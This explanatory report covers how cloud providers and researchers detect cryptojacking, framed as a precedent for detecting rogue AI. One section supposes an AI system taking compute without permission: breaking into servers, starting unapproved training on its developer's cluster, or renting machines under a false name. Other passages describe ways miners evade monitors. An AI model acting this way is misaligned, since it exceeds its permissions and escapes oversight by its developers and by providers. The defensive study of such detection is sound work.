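# Detecting Cryptojacking and Other Stolen Cloud Computing as a Precedent for Detecting Rogue AI

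## Stolen computing and the ways a host can notice it

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. The thief takes processor time and electricity, which the machine's owner or the customer renting it pays for. The thief usually wants no data and has no reason to break anything. Cloud providers and security firms have spent about a decade learning to detect this kind of theft. Their experience is one of the few precedents for the newer problem of finding an AI system that runs or trains itself on computers without permission.

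### Why thieves mine on other people's machines

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero record payments in a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block of transactions contains a hash of the block before it. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and nobody can predict that number without doing the calculation. To add a block, a miner combines the block's contents with a counter (the nonce), computes the hash, and checks whether the result meets a difficulty target. It almost never does, so the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Whoever first finds a valid hash broadcasts it and collects new coins plus transaction fees. *SoK*, a survey of cryptojacking research by Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021), explains that a miner's chance of winning is directly proportional to its hashing power. Adding hashing power requires more hardware and increases the miner's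 electricity bill.

If one hash in N meets the target, a miner needs N attempts on average, and for a big currency N is so large that a single ordinary computer could run for years without a win. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that divides the search into tasks, hands them out, collects the results and shares the rewards. This matters for detection because a machine that mines for a pool has to keep fetching tasks and sending back hashes for as long as it earns anything.

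An honest miner stops when the electricity costs more than the coins are worth, but a thief pays for neither electricity nor hardware and can profit even from a machine poorly suited to mining. Thieves can also choose a currency that suits the machines they hijack. Bitcoin mining moved from ordinary processors to graphics processors and eventually to chips built only for mining, and a hijacked server cannot compete with those. Monero's RandomX algorithm shuts out specialised chips and favours ordinary processors, and the currency's privacy features make the proceeds hard to trace.

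Much of the early theft took place in web browsers, where scripts from a company called Coinhive mined cryptocurrency on visitors' machines. Tekiner and colleagues report that after Coinhive closed in March 2019, attackers turned to cloud servers for their practically unlimited capacity, reliable connections and longer runs. The cloud was already a favourite target when Google Cloud published *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which cites a company threat report's finding that attackers had used 86% of compromised cloud instances (rented virtual machines) for mining.

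A thief earns more the longer the theft goes unnoticed, which is a reason to mine slowly. Tekiner and colleagues collected 6,269 websites with mining scripts, and 1,384 of them used a setting that leaves about 90% of the processor idle. At that setting, the thief earns roughly a tenth of what each machine could bring in.

### What the tenant and the provider can each observe

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources. A customer, or tenant, usually rents virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with others. A program called the hypervisor creates each virtual machine and allots it a portion of that hardware. The provider meters the use and bills the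 tenant.

The tenant can inspect the programs, files and logs inside the virtual machine, and can read the bill. Everything beneath the virtual machine belongs to the provider. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) make the same distinction in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, where a tenant who wants to hide something controls software in the rented space but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. A thief who hijacks a tenant's account gets only the tenant's access, so the thief can delete logs and switch off security software inside the virtual machine, but would need a further break-in to tamper with what the provider measures from beneath it.

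How much a provider can observe depends partly on technology and partly on contracts. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed privacy policies and spoke with large and small providers to find out what they already collect. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Can a tenant falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
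| Type of hardware rented, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service healthy | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each AI chip and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The tenant's code and data | Not normally | The question rarely arises |

The last row reflects a choice by providers at least as much as a physical limit. A hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, and Google uses this access to detect miners. According to Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview*, the service periodically scans the memory of running virtual machines for mining software, without pausing them, in projects that have the feature enabled. Ordinary security software runs inside the virtual machine, where an intruder may find and disable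 it.

### Six kinds of evidence

A host that wants to catch stolen computing can draw on:

- bills, where spending jumps or machines appear that nobody remembers ordering;
- network destinations, such as a connection to the address of a known mining pool;
- process signatures, meaning the code, file names or memory contents of a known mining program;
- processor counters, or hardware performance counters in full: registers in a processor that count low-level events such as instructions executed and cache misses (failed look-ups in the chip's fast memory);
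- graphics-processor readings of utilisation, power and temperature, which monitoring tools obtain through NVML, a software library from the chipmaker NVIDIA;
- physical measurement with an off-chip sensor, such as a current probe on a power cable, which the machine's software cannot alter.

A thief can rename a file in seconds. Changing how a miner communicates with its pool takes more work, but *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that this is still much easier than changing the mining algorithm, which requires revising the currency's own rules. A thief who computes some other hash earns nothing. Evidence from the computation itself should therefore be harder to disguise than evidence from file names or communication with the pool.

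Processor counters, which sit in dedicated hardware on the chip, measure activity close to the arithmetic itself. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) rates them as difficult for an attacker to spoof or sabotage. Reading them usually requires administrator privileges, which a provider has and an outside investigator may not. Physical measurements are even harder for an attacker to reach. The dataset behind *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the electric current that a graphics processor draws during training, inference and non-AI work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a meter outside the chip and tests this approach on simulated power data.

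The evidence that is hardest to fake, however, tends to be the least specific. A mining pool's address points to little besides mining, whereas heavy processor load all night could have almost any cause. Tekiner and colleagues warn that detectors that rely on processor load alone may raise many false alarms, because online games and rendering sites also load the processor heavily. Most of the detectors in their survey combine several measurements for this reason.

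### Known marks, odd behaviour and trained classifiers

A detector needs a measurement and a rule for which values should raise an alarm. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a standard reference from 2007, describes the two classic ways to set that rule.

Signature detection looks for a known mark of abuse, such as a mining program's code or a mining pool's address. It is simple and works very well on known threats, but a small change to the threat can evade it. In NIST's example, a rule that looks for an attachment named "freepics.exe" will miss the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe".

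In anomaly detection, the defender watches a system for days or weeks to build a profile of its normal behaviour, then raises an alarm when activity strays too far from that profile. This can catch a miner that nobody has seen before. But a large monthly file transfer may fall outside the observation period and set off a false alarm later. An intruder can also increase the load so gradually that an updating profile absorbs it, and if the intruder was there before the defender started watching, the profile will include the intruder's activity as normal.

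Many academic mining detectors take a middle approach. Researchers record miners and innocent programs as they run, label the recordings, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier does not need an exact match, so small changes to a miner affect detection less. However, its false alarm rate depends heavily on which innocent programs were recorded, and a public cloud runs a great many that no researcher thought to include.

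### Why most alarms can be false

Two numbers describe how a detector performs in a test. The detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. An operator who moves the alarm threshold usually improves one rate and worsens the other.

Neither number answers the question that matters to the person who receives an alarm, which is how likely the alarm is to be real. That is the precision: the share of flagged cases that are real. It depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are real before anyone applies a detector. Bayes' theorem connects them:

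precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 machines, of which 1,000 are mining. Its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 990 of the mining machines and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms are real, a precision of about 9%.

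On a laboratory test set in which half the programs are miners, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. For the provider, catching all 1,000 miners would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to about 91%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security long before cryptojacking existed. Axelsson imagined a small office network that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be, and Axelsson expected a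 security officer in that position to learn to ignore the alarms. These inputs were assumed, but false alarms are the limiting factor whenever real cases are rare. Heim and colleagues similarly worry that classifiers for AI workloads, with published accuracies of around 95%, might still make too many errors for a provider that has to report suspects to a regulator.

A second, different check can make a weak alarm more precise. Suppose the hypothetical provider runs another detector, with the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, on the 10,980 machines the first one flagged. If the two detectors err independently, about 980 miners and 100 innocent machines remain, and precision rises from 9% to 91%. Real detectors seldom err independently. For example, a long video-rendering job may look suspicious in the processor counters and on the power meter for the same reason. The gain is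 larger when the detectors use different kinds of evidence, and NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) recommends combining network monitoring with monitoring on the machine itself for most environments.

### From stolen mining to unauthorised AI

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Training computes and applies updates to those weights, while inference runs the finished model to produce outputs without changing the weights. Both are workloads, meaning computation that a machine is running, but they differ physically. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which data passes through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

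The difference is also visible at the scale of a data centre. Large training runs typically keep thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while the power that inference draws fluctuates irregularly. Heim and colleagues also expect a large training run to show regular patterns of traffic among its own machines and little traffic to or from the internet.

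A rogue AI system is one that acquires or uses computing resources without the permission of the people responsible for it or of the machines' owners. A host would see quite different signs depending on how the system does this. If it breaks into a stranger's server, much as a cryptojacker does, a tenant may notice the bill. If it starts an unapproved training run on its own developer's cluster, no outside victim receives an unexpected bill. If it rents machines under a false name, without the permission of the people responsible for it, but pays on time, the provider has no unpaid bill or complaining customer to alert it.

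There is some reason to expect that some of the six kinds of evidence would also reveal an AI system that runs or trains without permission. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier effort to find covert mining with processor counters as conceptually very similar to their own search for hidden training, and in both cases disguising the work reduces the evader's output. But an AI system doesn't need a mining pool or an algorithm set by a currency's rules. Mining on a rented machine is also nearly always abuse, because the rent normally exceeds the value of the coins, so a provider that recognises mining has usually found abuse. Many paying customers train and run AI models, so a provider that correctly recognises inference still has to find out whose it is and who allowed it, which better sensors alone cannot show.

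## How cloud providers catch mining in hijacked accounts and free trials

A thief who obtains the password to a company's cloud account can rent machines in the company's name and leave it with the bill. Microsoft has seen such thefts on its cloud service, Azure, run up more than $300,000 in fees. Its investigators describe a similar sequence of steps across cases, and nearly every step leaves evidence that the provider or the victim can notice.

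### From a stolen password to a running miner

The thief first needs a login with permission to create virtual machines. In nearly all the cases Microsoft investigated, the account lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Investigators found no trace of mass password guessing, so they suspect most of the passwords had leaked earlier. At this stage the provider can detect only the login. Thieves often connected through relay servers, from unusual places or with unusual software, and Azure's automatic scoring rated their logins as risky.

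Some thieves next move the victim's subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills rented resources, to another organisation's account. The victim's administrators can then no longer see everything that happens in it, and some of the records investigators need are in the other organisation's logs. Such transfers are unusual, and Azure has an alert for them.

Every account also has a quota, a cap on how many processor cores it can rent. Raising the cap is risky for a thief because Microsoft reviews the requests, and some require a support ticket. Unexpected increases are among the first things Microsoft's investigators look for. Some thieves raised quotas as much as a month before they created any machines, so a victim who noticed the increase would have far more warning than from any later step. Thieves without permission to raise the cap use whatever the account allows in one region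 after another, and a burst of refused orders for several kinds of machine can reveal them.

The thief then creates the machines quickly, to make money before somebody stops the theft. In one case this whole stage took three hours. The login had never created a machine, the victim had never rented graphics processors, and the new machines appeared in regions where the victim did no business. The thief had also automated the orders, so the same pattern repeated across several hijacked subscriptions.

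Finally, the thieves install graphics drivers in bulk and run a mining program that connects each machine to a mining pool. Microsoft regards a connection from a customer's machine to any mining pool as a strong sign of a break-in.

The sequence can run much faster than three hours. In *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes thefts from its customers that began on 2 November 2025. The thieves' scripts first checked how many machines each account could launch, then sent trial requests that test permissions without launching anything. Miners were running within 10 minutes of the first access. In one account, the scripts set up 14 groups of machines, each allowed to grow from 20 machines to 999.

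AWS's monitoring flagged logins from an unfamiliar network and location, requests that were unusual for those accounts, and connections to mining domains, and it combined these signs into a single critical alert. AWS suggests that customers who never send test requests treat one as an early warning. Its engineers recognised the campaign when they found similar techniques in several customers' accounts, which no single victim could have compared.

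Attackers who exploit a software flaw on a running server can mine on it without logging in to the customer's cloud account or ordering new machines. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), flaws in software that customers had installed accounted for 44.5% of break-ins to Google Cloud environments in the second half of 2025, against 27.2% for weak or missing credentials. In several incidents, attackers installed miners about 48 hours after a flaw was publicly disclosed. If the customer rents the server by the hour, the bill may not change, because a busy machine costs the same as an idle one. The provider then has only the network traffic and whatever it can measure of the computation to detect the mining.

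### Why mining is evidence of theft

Mining is a stronger sign of abuse than a login from a new place or a sudden need for a hundred machines, because plenty of honest customers do those things too. Microsoft points out that mining in the cloud is not financially viable for anyone who pays for the machines. The rent covers hardware, electricity, buildings and the provider's margin, while miners compete for coins with people who own their equipment and seek out cheap power. A customer who keeps mining on rented machines is therefore probably not the one paying for them.

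The argument has exceptions, but a provider can list most of them in advance. AWS allows mining with written approval and asks applicants for their business case, their plan for managing costs and the number of machines. Other customers run blockchain software that contacts the same addresses as a miner but doesn't mine. The remaining errors mostly come from misjudging whether the program was a miner.

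Google's often-repeated figure for the share of intruders who choose to mine, 86%, dates from 2021. NewsBTC reported at the time that the sample was 50, so the figure represents 43 cases. Google Cloud's *H2 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024) says that mining motivated 65% of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and 59% in the first half of 2024. The sample for the first half of 2024 may also have been small. The report's four shares for that period (58.8%, 23.5%, 11.8% and 5.9%) match 10, 4, 2 and 1 cases out of 17, though any multiple of those counts would also fit.

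The fall in mining's share from 86% to 59% is weak evidence of a trend, given the size of the samples. The shares also cover only discovered intrusions. Mining that doubles a bill is easier to notice than someone copying a database, so mining's share of all intrusions is probably lower. In the Google Cloud report for the second half of 2025, intruders went after data in 73% of the cloud-related incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Companies call in Mandiant for a different and generally more serious set of cases, so this figure doesn't show that mining has declined.

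### The alarms that providers sell or supply

The simplest alarm compares the addresses a machine contacts with a list of addresses known for cryptocurrency activity. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes two main versions in GuardDuty, the company's threat-detection service. One uses records of network traffic, and the other uses records of domain-name look-ups, which find the numerical address behind a name. AWS rates both as high severity. The traffic version doesn't cover IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, and neither version can recognise a mining pool that is missing from the lists. A customer with permitted blockchain activity can write a rule that silences the alert for a particular machine.

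Google Cloud describes two tests that its memory scanner uses to find the mining software itself. The first compares hashes of a running program's memory with hashes from known mining software. The second searches memory for patterns that miners need, such as the constants in a proof-of-work algorithm. Small changes to a miner can defeat the first test, but many of them should not defeat the second, because the constants are part of the currency's algorithm. A miner might still evade the second test by holding the constants in memory in some other form.

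The scanner can't read the memory of Confidential VMs, because Google encrypts it. Customers might want both privacy from the provider and scanning for intruders, but the encryption that keeps their secrets from the provider also hides a thief's program from the scanner, whether that program is mining or doing something else.

Cloud providers forecast each customer's spending from past bills and send a cost alert when actual spending is anomalous, which requires no information about what the machines are doing. AWS alerts are delayed largely because the billing data, according to AWS, can be up to 24 hours old. According to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*, ordinary alerts arrive the next day, and alerts for two AI services arrive much faster. According to the Azure in China edition of Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, the check runs 36 hours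 after each day ends so that the data are complete.

| Alarm | When it can fire | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's memory scan | When a machine starts, then every 30 minutes | Weak on Windows miners; no Confidential VMs or Arm processors |
| AWS cost alerts | Up to 24 hours after the usage | Need 10 days of history for a newly used service |
| Google cost alerts, general | The next day | Only deviations above set thresholds |
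| Google cost alerts, AI services | 20 to 40 minutes after the usage | Preview feature; covers the Gemini API and Vertex AI |
| Microsoft cost alerts | 36 hours after the day ends | Forecast draws on the previous 60 days |

Under Microsoft's schedule, a miner that starts just after midnight runs for 60 hours before the check begins. Thieves need only 10 minutes to start, so general cost alerts can limit the loss but not prevent it. AWS changed its method in November 2025 to shorten the delay somewhat (AWS, 2025). It used to compare an unfinished day with the totals of complete days, and now compares the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods from earlier days. This should also reduce false alarms for customers whose usage differs between morning and evening.

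A thief can also stay below the alert threshold. Google's example thresholds are $200 and 20%. If a customer normally spends $50,000 a day, a thief could use nearly $10,000 of computing a day without exceeding the 20% threshold. AWS's cost alerts also exclude products from outside sellers, including some language models, so they miss some of the charges from stolen model access.

### Charles Parks

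These cost alerts only help if a victim reads them. Charles Parks, a Nebraska man who promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert, opened the accounts himself, so there was no victim to alert. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, he registered numerous accounts with two well-known cloud providers under a variety of names, companies and email addresses. From about January to August 2021, he used more than $3.5 million of computing without paying for it and mined nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero.

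Those totals support Microsoft's economic argument. Each dollar of computing produced less than 29 cents in coins, so a customer who paid for the same machines would have lost more than 71 cents of every dollar. Parks kept the proceeds because the providers bore the whole cost, which averaged roughly $440,000 a month.

The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, though prosecutors don't specify when in those eight months. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, which would have explained a very large order of machines.

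He had also persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service. The same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) adds that he persuaded them to defer his bills. An unpaid balance is a provider's most reliable warning that a customer never intends to pay, but it looks normal when the provider has agreed to wait for the money. Using many accounts probably helped too, because each one would show only part of the debt.

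Parks later said in a video that he started by spending ten days writing a script. The scheme then lasted for months. Prosecutors mentioned no mining alert, and it is unclear whether either provider had one that covered his machines. Checking what the machines were computing would have contradicted his story about students far more directly than questioning him could. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

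### Free trials

Cloud providers commonly give new customers some free computing, and thieves can use that for mining too. Microsoft lists abusing free trials alongside hijacking accounts as a way to avoid paying. The provider bears the cost from the start, so no tenant will notice an unexpected bill. Cost alerts also have little data to use, because a new account doesn't have 60 days of past spending, or even 10, from which to forecast the next day's.

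Microsoft considers mining harder to spot in a hijacked account than in a free trial. A thief can pass off new machines as part of the real customer's normal activity, but a trial account has no such history. Providers can also set stricter rules for computing they give away. AWS bans mining with its free tier or promotional credits, with no exception for approved mining, so any mining correctly detected there breaks the rules.

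Providers keep free trials small, so a thief needs many of them to earn much. Part of the detection problem therefore arises at registration, where the provider has to work out whether a thousand new customers are really one person. Parks created the same problem at a larger scale by using many names and companies.

### How far to trust the alarms

Neither Google's documentation for its memory scanner nor AWS's for its cost alerts gives a detection rate or false positive rate, and there is little outside evidence. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Metric Selection For Root Cause Analysis of Cloud Infrastructure*, Mumcu (2025) studied mining in containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system and often run only briefly. The normal load on these systems changes so much that existing methods either raise too many false alarms or react too slowly.

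Mumcu began with two standard forecasting methods, ARIMA and Holt-Winters, which predict the next value of a series from its past values and treat a large prediction error as an anomaly. Classifiers trained on selected measurements of resource use caught cases that the forecasts missed. Averaging the classifiers' probability estimates gave higher precision and a higher detection rate than random guessing or any single model. This result is useful for choosing which methods to combine, but it doesn't show how many alarms would be false on a real cloud.

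The security company Sysdig (2022) made a much bolder claim, that its machine-learning detector blocks cryptojacking "with 99% precision". Its announcement gives neither the detection rate nor the share of tested programs that were miners, so readers can't work out how often the detector flags harmless programs. If it catches 99% of miners, 99% precision means it wrongly flags about 1% of harmless programs when half the programs are miners, but only about 1 in 100,000 when one program in a thousand is a miner.

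Precision also does not count the miners that a detector misses. Group-IB, another security company, described a Monero-mining campaign on Linux machines, discovered in May 2026, that evaded several of the usual checks. A disk scan would have found no mining program, the login records were incomplete, the miner ran under an innocent-looking process name, and blocking known mining domains did not reliably cut it off from its mining pool.

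The miner still had to keep its code in memory and use the processor, so a scanner in the hypervisor would have had evidence to examine. Group-IB recommends that defenders check both memory and behaviour, but it reports no test of such a scanner. The thieves had heavily modified a common mining program, so a match with known hashes was far from certain. The detection rate across the industry is unknown, because nobody can count the campaigns that were never found.

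Providers try to reduce false alarms by combining signals. Microsoft advises customers to link a risky login to what the same user does next, so that a login from an unusual location followed by a large order of graphics processors counts for more than either event alone. Google Cloud suggests that customers label projects where they expect heavy computing. The labels make an unexplained surge in other projects easier to notice and give investigators a starting point for telling a scientific simulation from a miner.

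### Suspending the account

When Google detects mining in a project (its term for a group of a customer's cloud resources), it warns the customer and may suspend the project. The customer can appeal by explaining what caused the problem, what they have done about it and whether it was intentional. A staff member reviews the appeal and, according to Google, usually replies within two business days.

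Whether to suspend first and review afterwards depends on the precision of the alarm and on what each mistake costs. Let L be the loss from leaving a real miner running during the review, and C the cost of cutting off an innocent customer for the same period. Suspending first does less harm on average only if

precision > C / (C + L)

At Parks's average of about $14,000 a day, L would be roughly $29,000 over two days. If an outage cost an innocent customer the same amount, suspension would be justified whenever the alarm was more likely right than wrong. If it cost ten times as much, the alarm would have to be right more than about 91% of the time. For a free trial, C is usually close to zero and the provider pays for L itself, so it has a strong reason to suspend quickly.

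The provider's incentives are less clear when the account belongs to a paying customer. Google Cloud holds customers responsible for charges that result from poorly secured resources, so the customer may have to pay for the stolen computing and will also suffer the outage. Google has a programme that helps some customers cover the cost of mining that its scanner missed, provided that they subscribe to the premium service and follow the recommended precautions.

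Customers have complained about wrongful suspensions on public forums for years. *Google Cloud project suspended, because of cryptocurrency mining* (Hadi, 2018) describes a service that relayed other people's mining traffic to a pool. The users mined on their own hardware, so it was wrong to infer from the traffic that the project itself was mining, but the suspension cut the operator off from the company's production database. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the suspension locked the operator of a web app for live events out of the logs that might have shown whether an intruder was responsible.

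None of these reports is independently verified, and people who won their appeals or really were mining have less reason to post. A sincere denial is also weak evidence that no mining took place, because the owner of a hijacked account may not know about it. In *I am not mining cryptocurrency*, a 2018 discussion, one person advised the complaining customer to change passwords and suggested that the suspension might have saved a lot of money.

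A plausible technical cause of some of the complaints is that long, heavy computation can resemble mining. Adarsh S (2020) reported that Google repeatedly flagged a machine that scheduled machine-learning jobs, restored it once after an appeal, and later suspended the entire project. In *Project repeatedly suspended*, Harrison (2019) described running a long series of calculations as a hobby and checking for signs of a break-in after each suspension. Four times, Google reinstated the account about two days after an appeal and suspended it again about a week later. The reviewers evidently accepted the explanation, but this did not prevent the account from being flagged again.

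## Detecting mining from processor counters and system calls

Processor load measures how hard a machine is working but not what it is computing, so a hobbyist's long calculation can look like mining. Processor counters and system calls, which are a program's requests to its operating system, give evidence about the computation itself. Researchers have built mining detectors from both for about a decade and often report scores above 95%, but most of those scores come from tests with few non-mining programs.

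### The mark that hashing leaves

A miner repeats one short calculation for as long as it runs, changing little except the nonce. In *An Application Agnostic Defense Against the Dark Arts of Cryptojacking*, Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues recorded a Monero miner on an ordinary four-core processor for about two hours. It averaged 647 hashes a second and never fell below 564.

The calculation also uses an unusual mix of instructions. Hash functions such as SHA-2 and SHA-3 scramble data largely with simple bit operations. Exclusive or (XOR) outputs a 1 wherever two inputs differ, a shift moves bits sideways, and a rotation is a shift that puts the bits pushed off one end back on at the other. Lachtar and colleagues simulated several cryptographic functions and a suite of ordinary benchmark programs, running a billion instructions of each. The table combines their counts with those in the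 team's shorter paper, *A Cross-stack Approach Towards Defending Against Cryptojacking* (2020).

| Program | XORs per billion instructions | Right rotations per billion instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 hashing | 337 million | 33 million |
| SHA-2 hashing | 170 million | 89 million |
| AES encryption | 84 million | 3 |
| Highest count in any ordinary benchmark | 43 million | 15 |

In an hour of everyday use, the most active ordinary application, an Instagram client, executed 5.2 billion rotations, shifts and XORs, while a live Monero miner executed 342 billion in an hour.

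A thief can rewrite the miner to avoid a particular instruction. For 64-bit numbers, for example,

rotate left by n = (shift left by n) OR (shift right by 64 − n)

This replaces one instruction with three, and a detector that counts only rotations would miss it. Lachtar and colleagues therefore count rotations, shifts and XORs together in a single counter. A thief could also build XOR out of AND, OR and NOT, but that takes five operations instead of one, which slows the hashing.

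Processor activity during mining varies by currency. Bitcoin's algorithm mainly uses the processor's arithmetic units, while Monero's depends heavily on memory. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) concluded that detectors should be trained to recognize the algorithms rather than the programs that run them, since there are many programs but a limited number of algorithms.

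System calls reflect the code around the hashing. A program makes one whenever it needs the operating system to open a file, send data or give another program a turn. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four families of mining malware. Three made heavy use of a call that gives up the processor, which helps a miner keep its load low. The fourth mostly used a call that sets how a program reacts to signals, such as an order to stop. An attempt to hide from load monitoring can therefore leave evidence in the system calls. But a currency's rules don't dictate which system calls a miner makes, so changing them would probably lose a thief fewer hashes than changing the arithmetic.

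### MineGuard and the signatures of mining algorithms

MineGuard (2017) used processor counters to detect mining in cloud virtual machines. It covered miners on both ordinary and graphics processors and allowed for the noise that virtualisation adds to the counts. Its developers reported a detection rate of about 99.7% and an overhead below 0.01%. Lachtar and colleagues later objected that it relied on general-purpose counters, such as those for page faults (a program's attempts to use memory that isn't ready for it). Many legitimate programs also cause page faults, so such counters can cause false alarms.

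Gangwal and colleagues published their detector two years after MineGuard. The way they built it is typical of the field:

1. They chose 28 events to count, including cache misses and mispredicted branches, which are the processor's wrong guesses about which instruction comes next.
2. They read each count ten times a second for 30 seconds, which gave 8,400 numbers per recording.
3. They summarised each event with 12 statistics, such as its mean and variance, and so reduced a recording to 336 numbers.
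4. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a recording shows mining.
5. They tested the forest on recordings that they had kept out of the training.

The choice of events matters because a processor can count only a few at a time. *CloudShield*, a study of anomaly detection in clouds, starts with 34 events and keeps the 13 that contribute most to the variation in normal workloads.

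The final decision also needs a threshold. A random forest normally goes with the majority of its trees, but an operator can require more votes to reduce false alarms. Lachtar and colleagues set a threshold directly on their single counter, flagging any program that executes more than 2.5 billion rotations, shifts and XORs in a minute. Monero mining executes about 5.7 billion. The rule caught both Monero and Zcash, another cryptocurrency, with a false positive rate under 2% across 153 programs. The only false alarms came from cryptographic functions running continuously, as might happen when encrypting a very large file.

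Gangwal and colleagues recorded the mining of 11 currencies and 11 demanding but innocent tasks, including video encoding, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation and a computer game, on two laptops, 50 times each. The random forest classified all test recordings correctly on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and five-second recordings worked almost as well. When the team trained the detector on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another, its accuracy was at least 99.7%. This supports the idea that the recorded pattern comes from the mining algorithm rather than from the particular program that runs it.

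A signature recorded on one laptop worked on another computer with the same processor model, however, but was useless on a different model. A provider would therefore have to record every mining algorithm on every type of processor it rents out. Gangwal and colleagues considered this laborious but feasible, since manufacturers release only a limited number of models.

A processor's manufacturer is well placed to do that work. Microsoft has built a detection technology from Intel into its Defender security software. The technology finds miners mainly from processor evidence and works on Intel Core processors from the sixth generation onwards.

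### CryptoGuard's two stages

CryptoGuard uses system calls instead of processor counters, so it doesn't need a new profile for each processor model, but it supports only x86 processors. A small agent on each Linux machine records system calls through eBPF, a feature that checks programs and then runs them inside the operating system's core. Following every process constantly would take a lot of computing power, so CryptoGuard first looks for suspicious machines and examines individual processes only on those.

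In the first stage, the agent counts the whole machine's system calls in a Count-Min Sketch, a table of approximate counts with d rows and w columns. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every kind of call to one column. When a program makes a call, the agent adds 1 to the matching cell in each row. Two kinds of call may share a cell, which can only make a count too high, so the best estimate for a call is the smallest of its d cells:

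estimate(s) = min over rows i of table[i][hᵢ(s)]

If the machine makes N calls in total, a table with w = ⌈e/ε⌉ columns and d = ⌈ln(1/δ)⌉ rows has at most a δ probability of overestimating a given count by more than εN. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the table needs 272 columns and 3 rows, or 816 cells. Linux has only a few hundred kinds of system call, so most of the saving probably comes from keeping one table per machine instead of one record per process.

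A neural network on a central server reads a series of these counts and flags the machine if they look suspicious. A second network then examines the order of the calls that each process on a flagged machine made in the last 30, 60 or 90 seconds. It classifies each process as benign or as belonging to one of two groups of miners, named after the malware families XMRig and Sysrv. The complete check takes about 85 seconds, most of which the agent spends collecting calls.

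Park and colleagues tested the system on 50 virtual machines with 123 samples of real mining malware, 100 of them from the Sysrv family. They also ran five common server programs under heavy artificial load. They report F1 scores, which combine precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R). In the first stage, the best neural network had an average F1 score of 96.4%, with a detection rate of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 2.4%. This improved little on a random forest, which scored 95.5%. The neural network helped more in the second stage, where the best one averaged 96.7%. Given 30 seconds of system calls, that network wrongly flagged 0.6% of the innocent recordings.

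The team also compared the second stage with three older detectors, which they rebuilt because the code was not public. A rule that flags any process using more than 10% of the processor caught 74% of the XMRig group and 68% of Sysrv. An older system-call detector caught 89% and 96%, and CryptoGuard caught 92% and 98%. System calls were clearly better evidence than processor load, but CryptoGuard's lead over the older system-call detector was small.

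The advertised overhead is a rise in processor use from 0.29% to 0.35%, measured on a nearly idle machine. But the processor use of busy server programs rose by an average of 10.97%, which a provider with thousands of busy servers would notice.

Stopping a miner is often not enough. Some miners change their process number every few seconds, and 40 of the 123 samples used the Linux job scheduler to start themselves again. CryptoGuard can block a miner's network connections, refuse the system calls it depends on, repeatedly kill every process with its name, and delete its files and scheduled jobs. Before killing anything, it checks for supporting evidence, such as a suspicious scheduled job. This protects some legitimate programs, but a miner that never schedules a restart may leave no such evidence.

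### Why laboratory scores may not carry over

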